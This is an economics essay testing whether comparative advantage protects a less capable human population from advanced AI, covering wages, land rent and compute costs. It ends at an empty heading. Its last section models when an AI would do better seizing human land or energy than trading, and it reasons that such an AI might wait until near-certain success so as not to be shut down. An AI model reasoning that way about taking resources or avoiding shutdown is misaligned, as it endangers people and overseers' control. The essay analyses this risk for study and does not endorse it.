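# Can comparative advantage protect a less capable population from a far more capable one?

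## What comparative advantage proves and what it assumes

Comparative advantage explains why two parties trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. David Ricardo gave the classic account in 1817 to show why a country might import goods that it could make at home with less labour than the exporting country uses. Some writers now apply the principle to artificial intelligence. They argue that even if AI systems surpass people at every kind of work, the systems will still gain by trading with people, so people will keep their jobs, feed themselves from their wages and come to no harm.

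The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people may keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, if something limits the supply of AI without limiting people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, extend the argument to physical safety, arguing that AIs with the right to own property and make contracts could gain more from steady trade with humans than from attacking them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, objects that taking another party's land can be more profitable than buying its labour. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, grants that people would find some kind of work but argues that it need not pay enough for them to eat.

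These four are not all disputing the same proposition, and the first job is to see what Ricardo's result actually establishes.

### The vocabulary

A party has an absolute advantage in a good when it can make that good with fewer resources than another party. The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best alternative use given up. A party has a comparative advantage in a good when its opportunity cost of making it is lower than the other party's, even if it needs more resources to make it.

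Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with Alice, a lawyer who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice has the absolute advantage at tax returns, but she hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

Ricardo measures the gains from trade against self-sufficiency, in which each party lives on only what it produces. The terms of trade are the rate at which one party's goods exchange for the other's, which determines how the two sides divide the gains.

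### Cloth and wine

In the example Ricardo made famous in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, England and Portugal each produce cloth and wine. He measured labour by the number of men working for a year. Modern retellings use hours, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

| Hours needed | One unit of cloth | One unit of wine | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 |
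| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Portugal is better at both. If each country makes one unit of each good for itself, the two work 390 hours in total. If England instead makes two units of cloth and Portugal makes two units of wine, England works 200 hours and Portugal 160, for a total of 360. If they then swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, each consumes what it did before, but England works 20 fewer hours and Portugal 10 fewer.

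The saving comes from the difference in opportunity costs. In England, a unit of cloth takes 100 hours of labor, which could have produced 100/120, or about 0.83, units of wine. In Portugal, it takes 90 hours, which could have produced 90/80, or 1.125, units of wine. Cloth therefore has a lower opportunity cost in England, and only opportunity cost matters here.

The same two ratios set the range of prices that both countries will accept. Suppose one unit of cloth trades for *p* units of wine. England then gives 1/*p* units of cloth for a unit of wine, and making that cloth takes 100/*p* hours. Making the wine at home would take 120 hours, so England trades only if 100/*p* is less than 120, which means *p* must exceed about 0.83. Portugal gives *p* units of wine for a unit of cloth. The wine takes 80*p* hours to make, and making the cloth at home would take 90, so Portugal trades only if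 *p* is below 1.125. Any price between these limits leaves both countries better off than self-sufficiency.

| One cloth buys | England's hours for one wine (120 at home) | Portugal's hours for one cloth (90 at home) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 wine | 120 | 67 |
| 0.9 wine | 111 | 72 |
| 1 wine | 100 | 80 |
| 1.1 wine | 91 | 88 |
| 1.125 wine | 89 | 90 |

Portugal takes the entire gain in the top row of the table and England takes it in the bottom row, but the argument so far doesn't determine which row applies. Ricardo assumed a one-for-one exchange. John Stuart Mill (1844), in *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations*, pointed out that Ricardo had left the division of the gain "entirely unnoticed" and showed that one country might, in an extreme case, get almost none of it. The price depends on what each side wants to buy and how badly. Mill later wrote in his textbook, *The Principles of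 Political Economy*, that "the market is cheapest to those whose demand is small." Recent defenders of the optimistic view concede that the division is not settled. An article on the economics site Econlib (2026) predicts that people will keep their place beside AI, but acknowledges that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the benefits are distributed.

Trade fails at the outset if the stronger party is better at everything by exactly the same proportion, because the two parties' opportunity costs are then equal and no price would benefit either. Mill's 1844 essay quotes a case in which cloth and corn each take 100 days' labour in Poland and 150 in England, so neither country has a reason to trade. If English corn took 200 days instead, trade would begin. But exact proportionality would be an unlikely coincidence between real populations that make many goods, so the optimists can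 reasonably set this case aside.

Even a very large gap in ability does not by itself destroy the gains from trade, and people who dismiss the theorem on that ground have misunderstood it. Suppose that Portugal becomes a thousand times faster at both goods, so that cloth takes it 0.09 hours and wine 0.08. Its opportunity cost of cloth is still 1.125 wine, so the range of acceptable prices is unchanged and England can gain exactly as much as before. The price may even shift in England's favour. If the Portuguese want more cloth than all of England can weave, some of them must keep weaving. As long as Portuguese buyers compete with one another, the price will then settle at the Portuguese cost of 1.125, and England will get the whole gain. A single buyer acting for all of Portugal could hold out for something close to 0.83.

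The gap does change relative pay. In the original example, an hour of English labour earns between 67% and 90% of what an hour of Portuguese labour earns. After the thousandfold improvement, it earns less than a thousandth. The English are no poorer in cloth and wine than they were, because an hour's work still brings them at least what it would have produced at home. In Ricardo's model, the only floor on the weaker party's income is what it could produce without trade.

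### Five conditions

The arithmetic is beyond dispute. Applying it to a strong and a weak population requires conditions that the two kingdoms meet so easily that a reader may not notice them:

- each party owns itself and its land;
- each can refuse to trade and live alone;
- each goes on existing whatever it earns;
- neither can replace the other with copies of itself;
- dealing with the other side costs little.

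Without ownership, workers would still specialise, but the benefit would no longer be mutual. A slaveholder has as much reason as a merchant to give each worker the task with the lowest opportunity cost. Coerced labour, meaning work obtained by force or threat on terms the worker cannot refuse, can be efficient in Ricardo's sense while the master takes the whole product. Salib and Goldstein build their proposal around this difficulty. They argue that a right to make contracts is worth little to a party whose earnings anyone may seize, and that if one side may destroy the other at will, its offers "resemble threats much more than bargains". They are writing about AIs in human hands, but the reasoning applies equally with the roles reversed.

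Ownership of land and other resources matters as much as ownership of oneself. The online essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a person who spends 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that can make a hamburger for 5 joules and a video for 20. The person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, which saves the person 10,000 joules and the AI 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one, so trading is its best option only while the person's energy is off limits to it.

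England can refuse any price below its lower limit of 0.83 because it can make wine at home in 120 hours. If it lost its vineyards, could not supply itself, and could not do without wine, it would accept 0.5, 0.1, or whatever price kept it alive. It would still do better by trading than by not trading, so the theorem would formally hold. But the alternative to trade would be so bad that doing better than it would offer little reassurance.

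Economists, usually without AI in mind, have looked most closely at the assumption that each party survives whatever it earns. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, observe that the standard theory of competitive markets rules out starvation by assuming that everybody could survive without trade. Since nobody has to trade, nobody can then die from trading. They drop this assumption and study what the market does. In their main example, farmers with identical skills but unequal holdings of land grow a single crop. Each unit of the crop requires fixed amounts of labour and land, and each farmer needs a minimum amount of food to survive.

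The numbers in this example illustrate the model and are not Coles and Hammond's. Suppose a unit of grain takes one day's work and one acre. Each farmer can work ten days and needs two units of grain to live. There are four acres per head, enough to feed everyone twice over, but 70% of the farmers own no land. Farming every acre takes four days' work per head, and ten are available. With so much surplus labour, competition pushes the wage down until a landless farmer who works all ten days earns exactly two units, the subsistence minimum. The wage cannot settle lower, because workers could not survive on less and the supply of labour would disappear. At that wage, only 40% of the population has work: the 30% who own land and 10% who are landless labourers. The other 60% starve, even though the land produces twice as much grain as the whole population needs.

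Coles and Hammond prove that this market's outcome is efficient even though some farmers die, in the economist's sense that no rearrangement could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The farmers who die own nothing but their labour. Coles and Hammond also find that, whenever there is enough food for everyone, redistributing land would save everybody, and so would a payment to each person funded by income tax. Subsidising food would not save anyone else. Yudkowsky raises the same problem when he objects that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone survives.

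Ricardo himself stated the condition about replacement. He wrote that if English capital and labour could move freely to Portugal, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would benefit from making both the wine and the cloth there. In his example, two units of each good take 340 hours if all are produced with Portuguese efficiency, and 360 if the countries specialise and trade. Trade is therefore the second-best arrangement, and is preferable only because capital and labour do not move freely. Ricardo attributed this to owners' insecurity about capital out of their sight and people's reluctance to leave the country of their birth, feelings that he said he "should be sorry to see weakened".

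The same holds for Alice and Betty. Betty can charge $300 because Alice's hours are limited. If Alice could hire a duplicate of herself for $400 an hour, the duplicate would finish the tax return for $200, and Betty would have to match that price or lose the job. She would still have a comparative advantage at tax returns, but it would be worth less to her. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work and finds the general form of this result, which is that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources that could do the same job. A comment under the online essay *AI alignment through comparative advantage* attributes the problem to an AI's lack of a fixed size. A person who wants only to compute prime numbers has a limited working day and needs other people to grow the food, whereas the amount of work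 an AI with the same goal can do is not fixed.

Salib and Goldstein answer that copies need chips and electricity. They think comparative advantage can persist as long as the AI is short of something that human workers do not use up, such as specialised chips. Energy would not qualify, because people need it too, and an AI short of energy would run its own servers before it would support a human worker. Whether comparative advantage persists therefore depends on which resource runs out first, which the theory does not predict.

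The last condition is that trading takes little time and effort compared with what it saves. Mill noted that many bulky goods never cross a border because carrying them would cost more than trade would save. Ricardo's two countries together save 30 hours on a one-for-one swap, which leaves a fair amount for shipping. But the Portugal that works a thousand times faster saves only a hundredth of an hour, or 36 seconds, by buying a unit of cloth at that rate instead of weaving it. Even if England gave up its entire share of the gain, Portugal would save only 84 seconds. Portugal would have to place the order, inspect the cloth and correct any mistakes within that time. England's possible gain is as large as ever, but Portugal's has shrunk a thousandfold, and the time and effort of dealing with slow and error-prone partners may not have shrunk at all. If they haven't, trade stops, and the weaker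 party loses even the work.

### What "protect" could mean

The claim that comparative advantage will protect a population can mean that its members will still have some work to do, that the work will pay at least a subsistence wage (the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive), or that they will keep their land and their lives. Writers easily switch between these meanings because all three hold in Ricardo's example.

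The theorem supports the claim that some work remains for the weaker party. Unless the two sides' costs are exactly proportional, or the costs of trading cancel the gain, the weaker party can sell something at a price that benefits both. But the existence of work guarantees little, since, as Barnett remarks, anyone can create a job by agreeing to work for nothing.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Beyond employment, all that follows under the theorem is a gain over self-sufficiency, and only for a party that could be self-sufficient. Suppose an English household works 2,200 hours a year and alone produces ten units each of cloth and wine. Trading one for one, it gets eleven of each, or about 11.6 at the best price Portugal would accept. If the household needs nine of each to live, it was already safe and trade makes it more comfortable. If it needs twelve, it will starve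 even though it specialises and gains from every exchange. Trade can sometimes give a household enough to live on when it could not produce enough alone, but only if the gain covers the shortfall.

People also earn income from investments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but expect this other income to leave most people much better off. That could well be right for people who own something. They would then depend less on the price of their labour and more on the security of their property, which falls under the last of the three meanings.

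The theorem has no bearing on whether the weaker party keeps its land and its life. Ricardo compared trading with a neighbour to leaving the neighbour alone, and proved that trading is better. A much stronger party can also take what the neighbour has. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what English land would yield in Portuguese hands and the resources Portugal would need to seize it, and Ricardo's example includes neither figure. Salib and Goldstein argue for protection against such seizure, but they use a separate model of conflict, in which enforceable rights and a long run of future exchanges make peace worth more than attack.

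## Wages when the stronger party can be copied and land is scarce

Even if everyone respects property, so that nobody takes the weaker party's land or forces its members to work, those who own little besides their labour must live on wages. Whether those wages cover food and shelter depends on how much it costs to make another copy of the stronger party and what resources the copies use up, both of which Ricardo's example leaves out.

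### Scarce computing power

Noah Smith bases his case for high wages on the fact that AI needs computing power and people don't. In the 2026 repost of his essay on Noahpinion, he imagines that one gigaflop of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour in medicine or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is five times as productive in medicine, but using it there means giving up $2,000 of engineering an hour, for a net loss of $1,000. The human doctor gives up very little by seeing patients and so keeps the job.

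Smith adds that such jobs could pay very well, because a society made rich by AI would have money to spend on them. If income per head reached $10 million, people would hardly notice a $2,000 doctor's bill. He also argues that "no amount of physical abundance" can make comparative advantage irrelevant, however plentiful AI becomes. He reasons that more AI leads to more output and spending, which raises the value of AI's best uses and therefore the cost of diverting it to its worst ones.

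That reasoning holds while compute is limited. But if a gigaflop earns $2,000 an hour, people have a strong incentive to build more. Suppose one more gigaflop costs $500 an hour to provide, including chips, buildings and electricity. The new capacity goes into engineering first. As the best engineering projects run out, another gigaflop earns less there, and once it would earn under $1,000 an hour, it becomes profitable to use AIs in medicine too. Building continues until a gigaflop earns only its $500 cost in either job. A human doctor does a fifth as much in an hour, so no clinic will pay a human doctor more than $100 an hour. If the cost of a gigaflop falls to $50, that limit falls to $10.

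The ceiling on the human wage is thus 0.2 times the cost of providing a gigaflop, and it starts to limit the wage when that cost falls below $1,000. Growing demand doesn't raise the ceiling, because builders meet the demand with more gigaflops. The opportunity cost of AI never reaches zero, as Smith says, because a gigaflop always ties up chips and power that had other uses. But if it falls far enough, a fifth of it won't buy enough food for a doctor. Smith's claim about abundance therefore holds only if something stops people from building more compute.

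Smith grants this in the repost, where he says he was arguing only that good jobs are possible. Like Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't count energy as the kind of limit that would secure those jobs. If turning energy into compute were easy, he writes, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford electricity or food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He now says the danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and he wants laws that limit how much of either can go to data centres.

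In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman asks why anyone interested only in material wealth would spend resources on feeding people when the same resources could build chip factories. Smith answers that whether it pays to keep expanding compute "depends on technological considerations". They agree that people will have plenty of work if nature or the law restricts the supply of AI, and that people could do without work if they shared in the wealth. If neither happens, and AI replaces human skills across the board, many people could become destitute.

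Smith's evidence for a natural limit is Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But the ceiling on wages depends on the price of computation, which can fall even as factories get more expensive if each new factory produces enough more than the last. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, report that the compute used in leading AI systems had been doubling roughly every six months over the previous decade. Better software also reduces the compute that a given job takes. According to figures in Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, and more efficient hardware contributed another factor of 45.

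Thompson and colleagues doubt that hardware can keep up this pace. The price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, and chip components are now approaching the scale of atoms. The pace has held up longer for AI chips, but they face the same physical limits. These limits could delay the fall in wages for a long time, but they wouldn't restore Smith's result, because the ceiling on wages can be low even if the cost of compute eventually stops falling.

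### What ten dollars buys

When pay drops from $200 an hour to $10, some prices fall in proportion. An hour with an AI doctor used to cost $1,000 and now costs $50, so an hour's wage still buys a fifth of it. The same is true of anything else that compute can make without using much of anything scarce, but not of land. The table shows a doctor who earns the highest wage the ceiling allows and whose rent stays at $100.

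| Cost of a gigaflop for an hour | Doctor's hourly wage | Hours with an AI doctor that an hour's wage buys | Hours of work to pay $100 in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $500 | $100 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $50 | $10 | 0.2 | 10 |

Restrepo's growth model, which ties wages to the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, covers the third column but not the fourth. In the model, people earn the most in the jobs that would take the most compute to replace. They may also keep some work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality, but this work pays less than the compute to replace them would cost, since otherwise someone would automate it.

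He argues that workers as a group nevertheless earn more than they did before AI. If a small, representative fraction of them moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old way of working, they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they were adding to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But no move can raise total output in a competitive market, so they must be earning at least their old wages where they are.

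The zone would need land, and its farms and houses would have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if anything besides compute and human skill is scarce, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues are less confident. They point out that rare minerals, space and energy could all hold back growth, and that his conclusion holds only if AI can replace those as well as labour. They also note that he compares full automation with no automation, which leaves open whether workers would gain from full automation compared with today's partly automated economy.

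In Restrepo's model, labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero even if wages rise. He cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the economy could eventually command 10^54. At the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. But a person can live well on a tiny share of an enormous income, provided the wage buys enough of the things that machines can't make more of.

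### The case for rising wages

History supports the optimists. Machines have been replacing human labour for more than two centuries, and wages have risen enormously. Smith observes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. A worker of ordinary ability is also much better off today than in 1800, despite sharing a labour market with many more people who are better at everything. Adding capable workers to an economy doesn't by itself impoverish the less capable ones, because the newcomers also buy things, save and build.

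There is theory behind this too. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) recounts a proof that Herbert Simon published in 1965. In Simon's economy, people make a single good from labour and capital, and they can either eat the good or use it as capital. Let *a* be the hours of labour and *b* the capital needed to make one unit, *w* the wage and *r* the interest rate. Competition makes the cost of a unit equal to its price, which is 1:

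*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

If a unit of output sells for 1 and takes half an hour of labour and half a unit of capital, then at an interest rate of 10% the capital costs 0.55, which leaves a wage of 0.9 an hour. If an invention cuts the capital needed to 0.45, the capital costs 0.495 and the wage rises to 1.01, even though each unit still takes half an hour of labour. Savers will supply as much capital as anyone wants at 10%, so the owners of capital still earn 10% and the rest of the gain goes to wages.

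In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) extend this result to an economy with many goods and many kinds of worker. They assume perfect competition, a constant interest rate, and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Under these assumptions, an improvement in technology must raise the real wage of at least one kind of worker. It raises the average wage if capital goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and everyone's wage if workers can move freely between occupations.

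This result is stronger than pessimists usually acknowledge, because it holds even if machines can do everything. But it requires the interest rate to stay constant, and full automation may well raise that rate. If each unit of output uses 0.45 units of capital and the interest rate rises from 10% to 40%, Simon's wage falls to 0.74, lower than before the invention. In a comment under the Digitopoly article, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues, including Restrepo, were working on a model that overturns the result by making capital harder to supply.

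Interest rates could rise because machines that build machines need no workers. Savers who can earn 40% on such machines won't accept 5% on a tool for a human to use, so they stop paying for the tools that make human labour productive. Saving might eventually bring the return back down, but the return may stay high indefinitely if each round of machines can build the next without running short of anything. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have settled into a steady state, which an economy with permanently high returns of this kind never does.

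### What happens when the last task goes

Korinek and Suh model this kind of economy by dividing all human work into tiny tasks and ranking them by how much computation each one takes. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so a shortage of one limits output even when others are plentiful. Wages stay high as long as some tasks need people and there is enough capital to make labor scarce by comparison. Once machines can do every task, a worker's labor is worth the same as the capital that would do the same work.

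In their simulation of full automation over 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. The wage goes from about 1.4 units of output, the level implied by their starting values, to 0.5, so workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay while the economy grows at 18% a year. The return on capital after depreciation is then 40%, ten times what households in the model need to maintain their savings. Caselli and Manning exclude such a rise in the interest rate.

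The size of that fall is less certain than the reason for it. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital does exactly as much as one unit of labour in every automated task. If replacing a worker took much more capital, the final wage would be higher, and theory alone can't rule out that it would exceed the starting wage. In his essay, Smith reads their model as predicting a sudden but incomplete collapse in wages, which seems fair as long as land is left out.

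Wages can also avoid the collapse if the supply of difficult tasks never runs out. In that case, according to Korinek and Suh, people remain scarce and wages grow forever if automation is slow enough for saving and investment to keep up. In one of their scenarios, wages collapse when AI automates a large share of work at once, then recover from about the ninth year as capital catches up. Society might also reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labour scarce.

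*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes another way people could keep earning wages. Moravec's paradox is that things people find effortless, like walking or picking up a cup, can take a machine far more computation than mathematics does. If essential physical work needs enough compute, people will go on doing it for a long time and labour will keep a share of income. Labour keeps that share indefinitely only if machines can never do the work or if compute stops growing. If a population can live on its wages for this reason, its safety depends on the machines' limits lasting.

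### Adding land

Even with constant returns to scale and a constant interest rate, wages can fall if production needs a fixed factor, which is an input, such as land, that nobody can make more of. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that if robots needed some rare earth, the gains from new technology might go to whoever owned it. With a fixed factor, the cost of a unit in Simon's equation would include a third term for rent, and rising rent could offset everything the invention saved.

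Barnett builds his argument for wages below subsistence around this possibility. He supposes that AGI, artificial general intelligence, can replace human workers at every task. Barnett then writes total output as

*Y* = *A L*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *W* is land. Labour includes AIs as well as people. In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. This makes the wage equal to *aY*/*L* and the rent on an acre equal to *cY*/*W*.

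Suppose labour and capital both grow by a factor of *s* while land and technology stay the same. Output grows by a factor of *s*^(*a* + *b*), which is *s*^(1 − *c*). The wage changes in proportion to output per unit of labour, so it is multiplied by *s*^(−*c*). The amount of land is fixed, so rent rises by the same factor as output, *s*^(1 − *c*). If a tenth of all income goes to landowners, *c* is 0.1. A thousandfold increase in labour and capital then multiplies the wage by 1,000^(−0.1), or almost exactly a half, and rent by 1,000^0.9, or about 500. An hour's wage therefore rents a thousandth as much land as before.

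If *c* were zero, the wage wouldn't change, however many AIs arrived. This is the simplest form of the optimists' case, in which each new worker comes with the tools needed to employ it. Natural resources earn only a small part of income today, so optimists can fairly argue that a small *c* is realistic. The next table shows how much the wage depends on *c*. The last column gives the growth in labour and capital that would bring a worker from twenty times the subsistence wage down to subsistence if technology stood still.

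| Land's share of income (*c*) | Wage after thousandfold growth | Improvement in technology that offsets it | Growth that takes the wage from 20 times subsistence to subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% of what it was | 2 times | 10 trillion times |
| 0.2 | 25% | 4 times | 3.2 million times |
| 0.3 | 13% | 8 times | about 22,000 times |

With a land share of 0.1, technology has to double to make up for a thousandfold expansion. If the expansion took 20 years, productivity would have to grow about 3.5% a year, which is fast but doesn't look impossible if AIs are also doing the research. Wages measured in goods generally are therefore in less danger than the phrase "below subsistence" suggests, at least for workers who start well above subsistence.

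Better technology can't restore a worker's ability to pay for the land that grows their food, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. The relative price of labour and land in this model is (*a*/*c*) × (*W*/*L*), which doesn't depend on *A*. The model that Korinek and Suh use for minerals has the same property. Suppose a worker earns $200 a day and eats what grows on a plot that rents for $1 a day. After the thousandfold expansion, the wage is $100 and the plot costs about $500. If technology then doubles, the wage returns to $200 but the plot costs about $1,000. The worker can then eat only if someone grows the same food on less than a fifth of the land.

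Farming could become far more compact, and AIs might run in deserts or at sea, where their demand for space wouldn't raise the price of farmland much. The formula treats all land as the same and doesn't distinguish food from other goods, so it can't show how likely this is. Barnett expects that most land will eventually be convertible to computing. He adds that in an economy of humans alone, starvation puts a floor under wages. AIs that can run on less remove this floor, and competition can push the wage down to the cost of running one of them.

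Barnett doesn't expect this to happen immediately. While technology is still advancing quickly, it may raise wages faster than the shortage of land lowers them, as it has done since the Industrial Revolution. But technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In January 2025, Barnett put the chance that human wages would fall below subsistence at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are personal guesses rather than results of the formula, and they partly reflect regulation and people's preference for human workers.

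Korinek and Suh find that even an endless supply of difficult tasks does not protect wages when a factor such as land is fixed. In a simulation where the fixed factor earns a tenth of income and machines automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Each machine added to the same land adds less output than the last, so people stop investing in more machines while automation continues. With the interest and depreciation rates from their other simulations, the wage ends up near 0.14. Without the fixed factor, wages in the same scenario rise forever. The simulation holds the general level of technology constant, but elsewhere in the paper they show that automating research could raise wages along with everything else. Both results can hold in different periods if research speeds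 up first and runs into limits later.

### Who owns the land

The thousandfold expansion that halves the wage makes landowners rich. Suppose that before the AIs arrive, all workers are human and total output is 100, of which 60 goes to workers, 30 to the owners of capital and 10 to landowners. The number of human workers doesn't change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 50,119 |
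| Wages of human workers | 60 | 30 |
| Land rent | 10 | 5,012 |
| Human wages and land rent together | 70 | 5,042 |

If the humans own all the land, their income from land and labour is 72 times what it was, even though they have no share in the AIs or the capital. Wages are now a negligible part of that income. In a footnote, Restrepo makes the general point that when other resources are scarce, wages may fall, but the sum of wages and the returns to those resources must still rise. He says AI can't make people collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

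Whether everyone in the less capable population gains depends on who owns the land. If a hundred households own equal shares, each has an income of about 50, up from 0.7. If thirty of them own all of it, each of those thirty has about 167, while the other seventy live on a wage of 0.3, half what they earned before. The seventy still have a comparative advantage in something, and someone will still hire them. But if the subsistence wage is 0.4, they starve in a society that is 72 times richer, just as the landless farmers in Coles and Hammond's model starved when there was enough grain for everyone.

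Owners can also lose their position without anyone wronging them. A family that sold its farm before anybody foresaw the expansion might have received twenty years' rent for it. At the new rents, the buyer would earn that back in about two weeks. The family's descendants would then have only their labour to sell, and it would buy a thousandth as much land as labour did at the time of the sale.

How a population fares also depends on which land it owns. If the stronger party wants that land for its sunlight or copper, the population can live on the rent without working. If nobody wants the land, it earns no rent, however secure the population's title. People whose land can feed them can fall back on self-sufficiency, as England could in Ricardo's example. Otherwise, they have to buy food grown on someone else's land with wages that buy less and less of it. They then can't get an adequate income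 from either land or work, even though nobody has broken a law or refused to trade with them.

Several of these writers' remedies amount to giving people something to own. In his emails to Newman, Smith proposes nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to the public through a fund like Alaska's, which he thinks would be easier than collective ownership of AI and have the same effect in the long run. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Either could keep a population comfortable when its labour was worth almost nothing. But the owners would depend on the stronger party to keep paying them rent when it had little use for their work, and if rent rose five-hundredfold, so would the amount that party could save by not paying.

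## When taking pays better than trading

A population that lives on rent is safe only while its tenant would lose by seizing the land. Suppose the stronger party farms a territory that yields 100 a year and pays the owners 90 in rent, keeping 10. If it seized the land, it would keep all 100 a year, but it would first have to bear the cost of driving the owners off.

The same comparison covers every kind of dealing between the two sides. Let *g* be the stronger party's yearly gain from trade and *v* the yearly value to it of what the weaker party occupies. *K* is the one-off cost of taking it, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the stronger party values future income below present income. An income that never ends is worth its yearly amount divided by *r*. Trading is therefore worth *g*/*r*, and taking is worth *v*/*r* minus *K*. Taking pays better when

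(*v* − *g*)/*r* > *K*

In the example, with *r* at 5%, trade is worth 200 and the land is worth 2,000, so the stronger party does better by taking the land if conquest costs less than 1,800. An investor who wanted a 5% return would also pay 1,800 for the right to collect the 90 in rent. The stronger party is therefore in effect choosing between buying the owners out and removing them by force.

| *v* | *g* | *r* | Taking pays if it costs less than |
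|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 1,800 |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 19,800 |
| 100 | 50 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 120 | 5% | never pays |

Patience favours whichever option brings in more each year, so when *v* is larger than *g*, a patient party will spend more on a conquest than an impatient one, as the second row shows. A risk of failure lowers the amount worth spending. If the attempt succeeds only half the time and a failure ends the trade, the threshold in the first row falls from 1,800 to 800. If it succeeds one time in ten, taking is never better than trading.

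As a party becomes more capable, *v* tends to rise because the party gets more out of each acre, and *K* tends to fall because it needs fewer resources to fight. Its gain from trade is limited, because nobody gains more from buying something than it would cost to get it another way. Cheaper computing lowers that limit, as with the doctor's wage.

*v* also has a ceiling, which pessimists sometimes overlook. If the stronger party could get the same yield from an empty desert for an extra 20 a year, the occupied land is worth only 20 a year more than the desert. The threshold then drops to 200, and a fairly cheap defence would deter an attack. Some optimists about AI extend this argument to the solar system, which they say is so big that superintelligent machines would have no reason to bother with Earth.

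### Sunlight and hamburgers

The argument from empty space works only if the stronger party stops expanding before it wants the occupied land too. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so the AIs would give up that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for it. The same fraction of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he doesn't give that amount to a stranger just because he would never miss it.

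To buy the sunlight instead, humanity would have to turn it into something the AIs valued more than whatever the AIs could make from it. Comparative advantage does not imply that humanity could do this. Yudkowsky compares buying the sunlight to selling Arnault a cookie for $77, which would work only if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77 and could not get one more cheaply elsewhere.

This comparison suits sunlight better than land. A shell of collectors would darken Earth as a side effect, so sparing the planet would take extra effort. People already live on the land, and if they resist, removing them may cost more than the $77 the land is worth. Yudkowsky also points out that keeping people alive would take little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Any AI that cared about people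 even slightly could spare that much energy, but its affection, rather than trade, would then be protecting them.

The hamburger and cat video example in Stuart Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives values for *g* and *v*. The AI saved 10 joules by buying a video for two hamburgers. It would have saved 15 if the person had accepted one hamburger, and no price could save it more than the 20 joules it would use to make the video itself. Seizing the energy that the person put into the video would gain it 10,000 joules, a thousand times what it saved by trading at Armstrong's price. If the AI became ten times as efficient at making both products, taking would be worth ten thousand times as much as trading at the same price.

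Armstrong adds that if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the universe lasted one day, the AI would attempt the seizure even with one chance in 50,000 of success. This overstates the case. The AI could make 50,000 videos with a day's worth of the person's energy, so at those odds the attempt gains it one video on average, which is worthwhile only if it loses less than a video's worth by failing. If failure also ends the day's trade, which saves the AI 1,000 joules, or 50 videos' worth, the AI needs a chance better than one in 1,000. Armstrong thinks a longer future would make the AI accept even worse odds. That is true if failure brings a fixed loss, such as some equipment. But if failure ended trade for good, a longer future would increase the gain from success and the loss from failure in proportion, so the AI would need the same odds as before. And if people responded to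 a failed attempt by shutting the AI down, it would lose all its own resources, so it might wait until it was nearly certain to win.

Countries seldom face ratios that favor taking so strongly. Armstrong observes that hardly any country is better than another at everything, and that most of an invaded country's value lies in its infrastructure and people. War damages the infrastructure, and an invader needs time and effort to get any use out of the people.

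### Skills that force cannot capture

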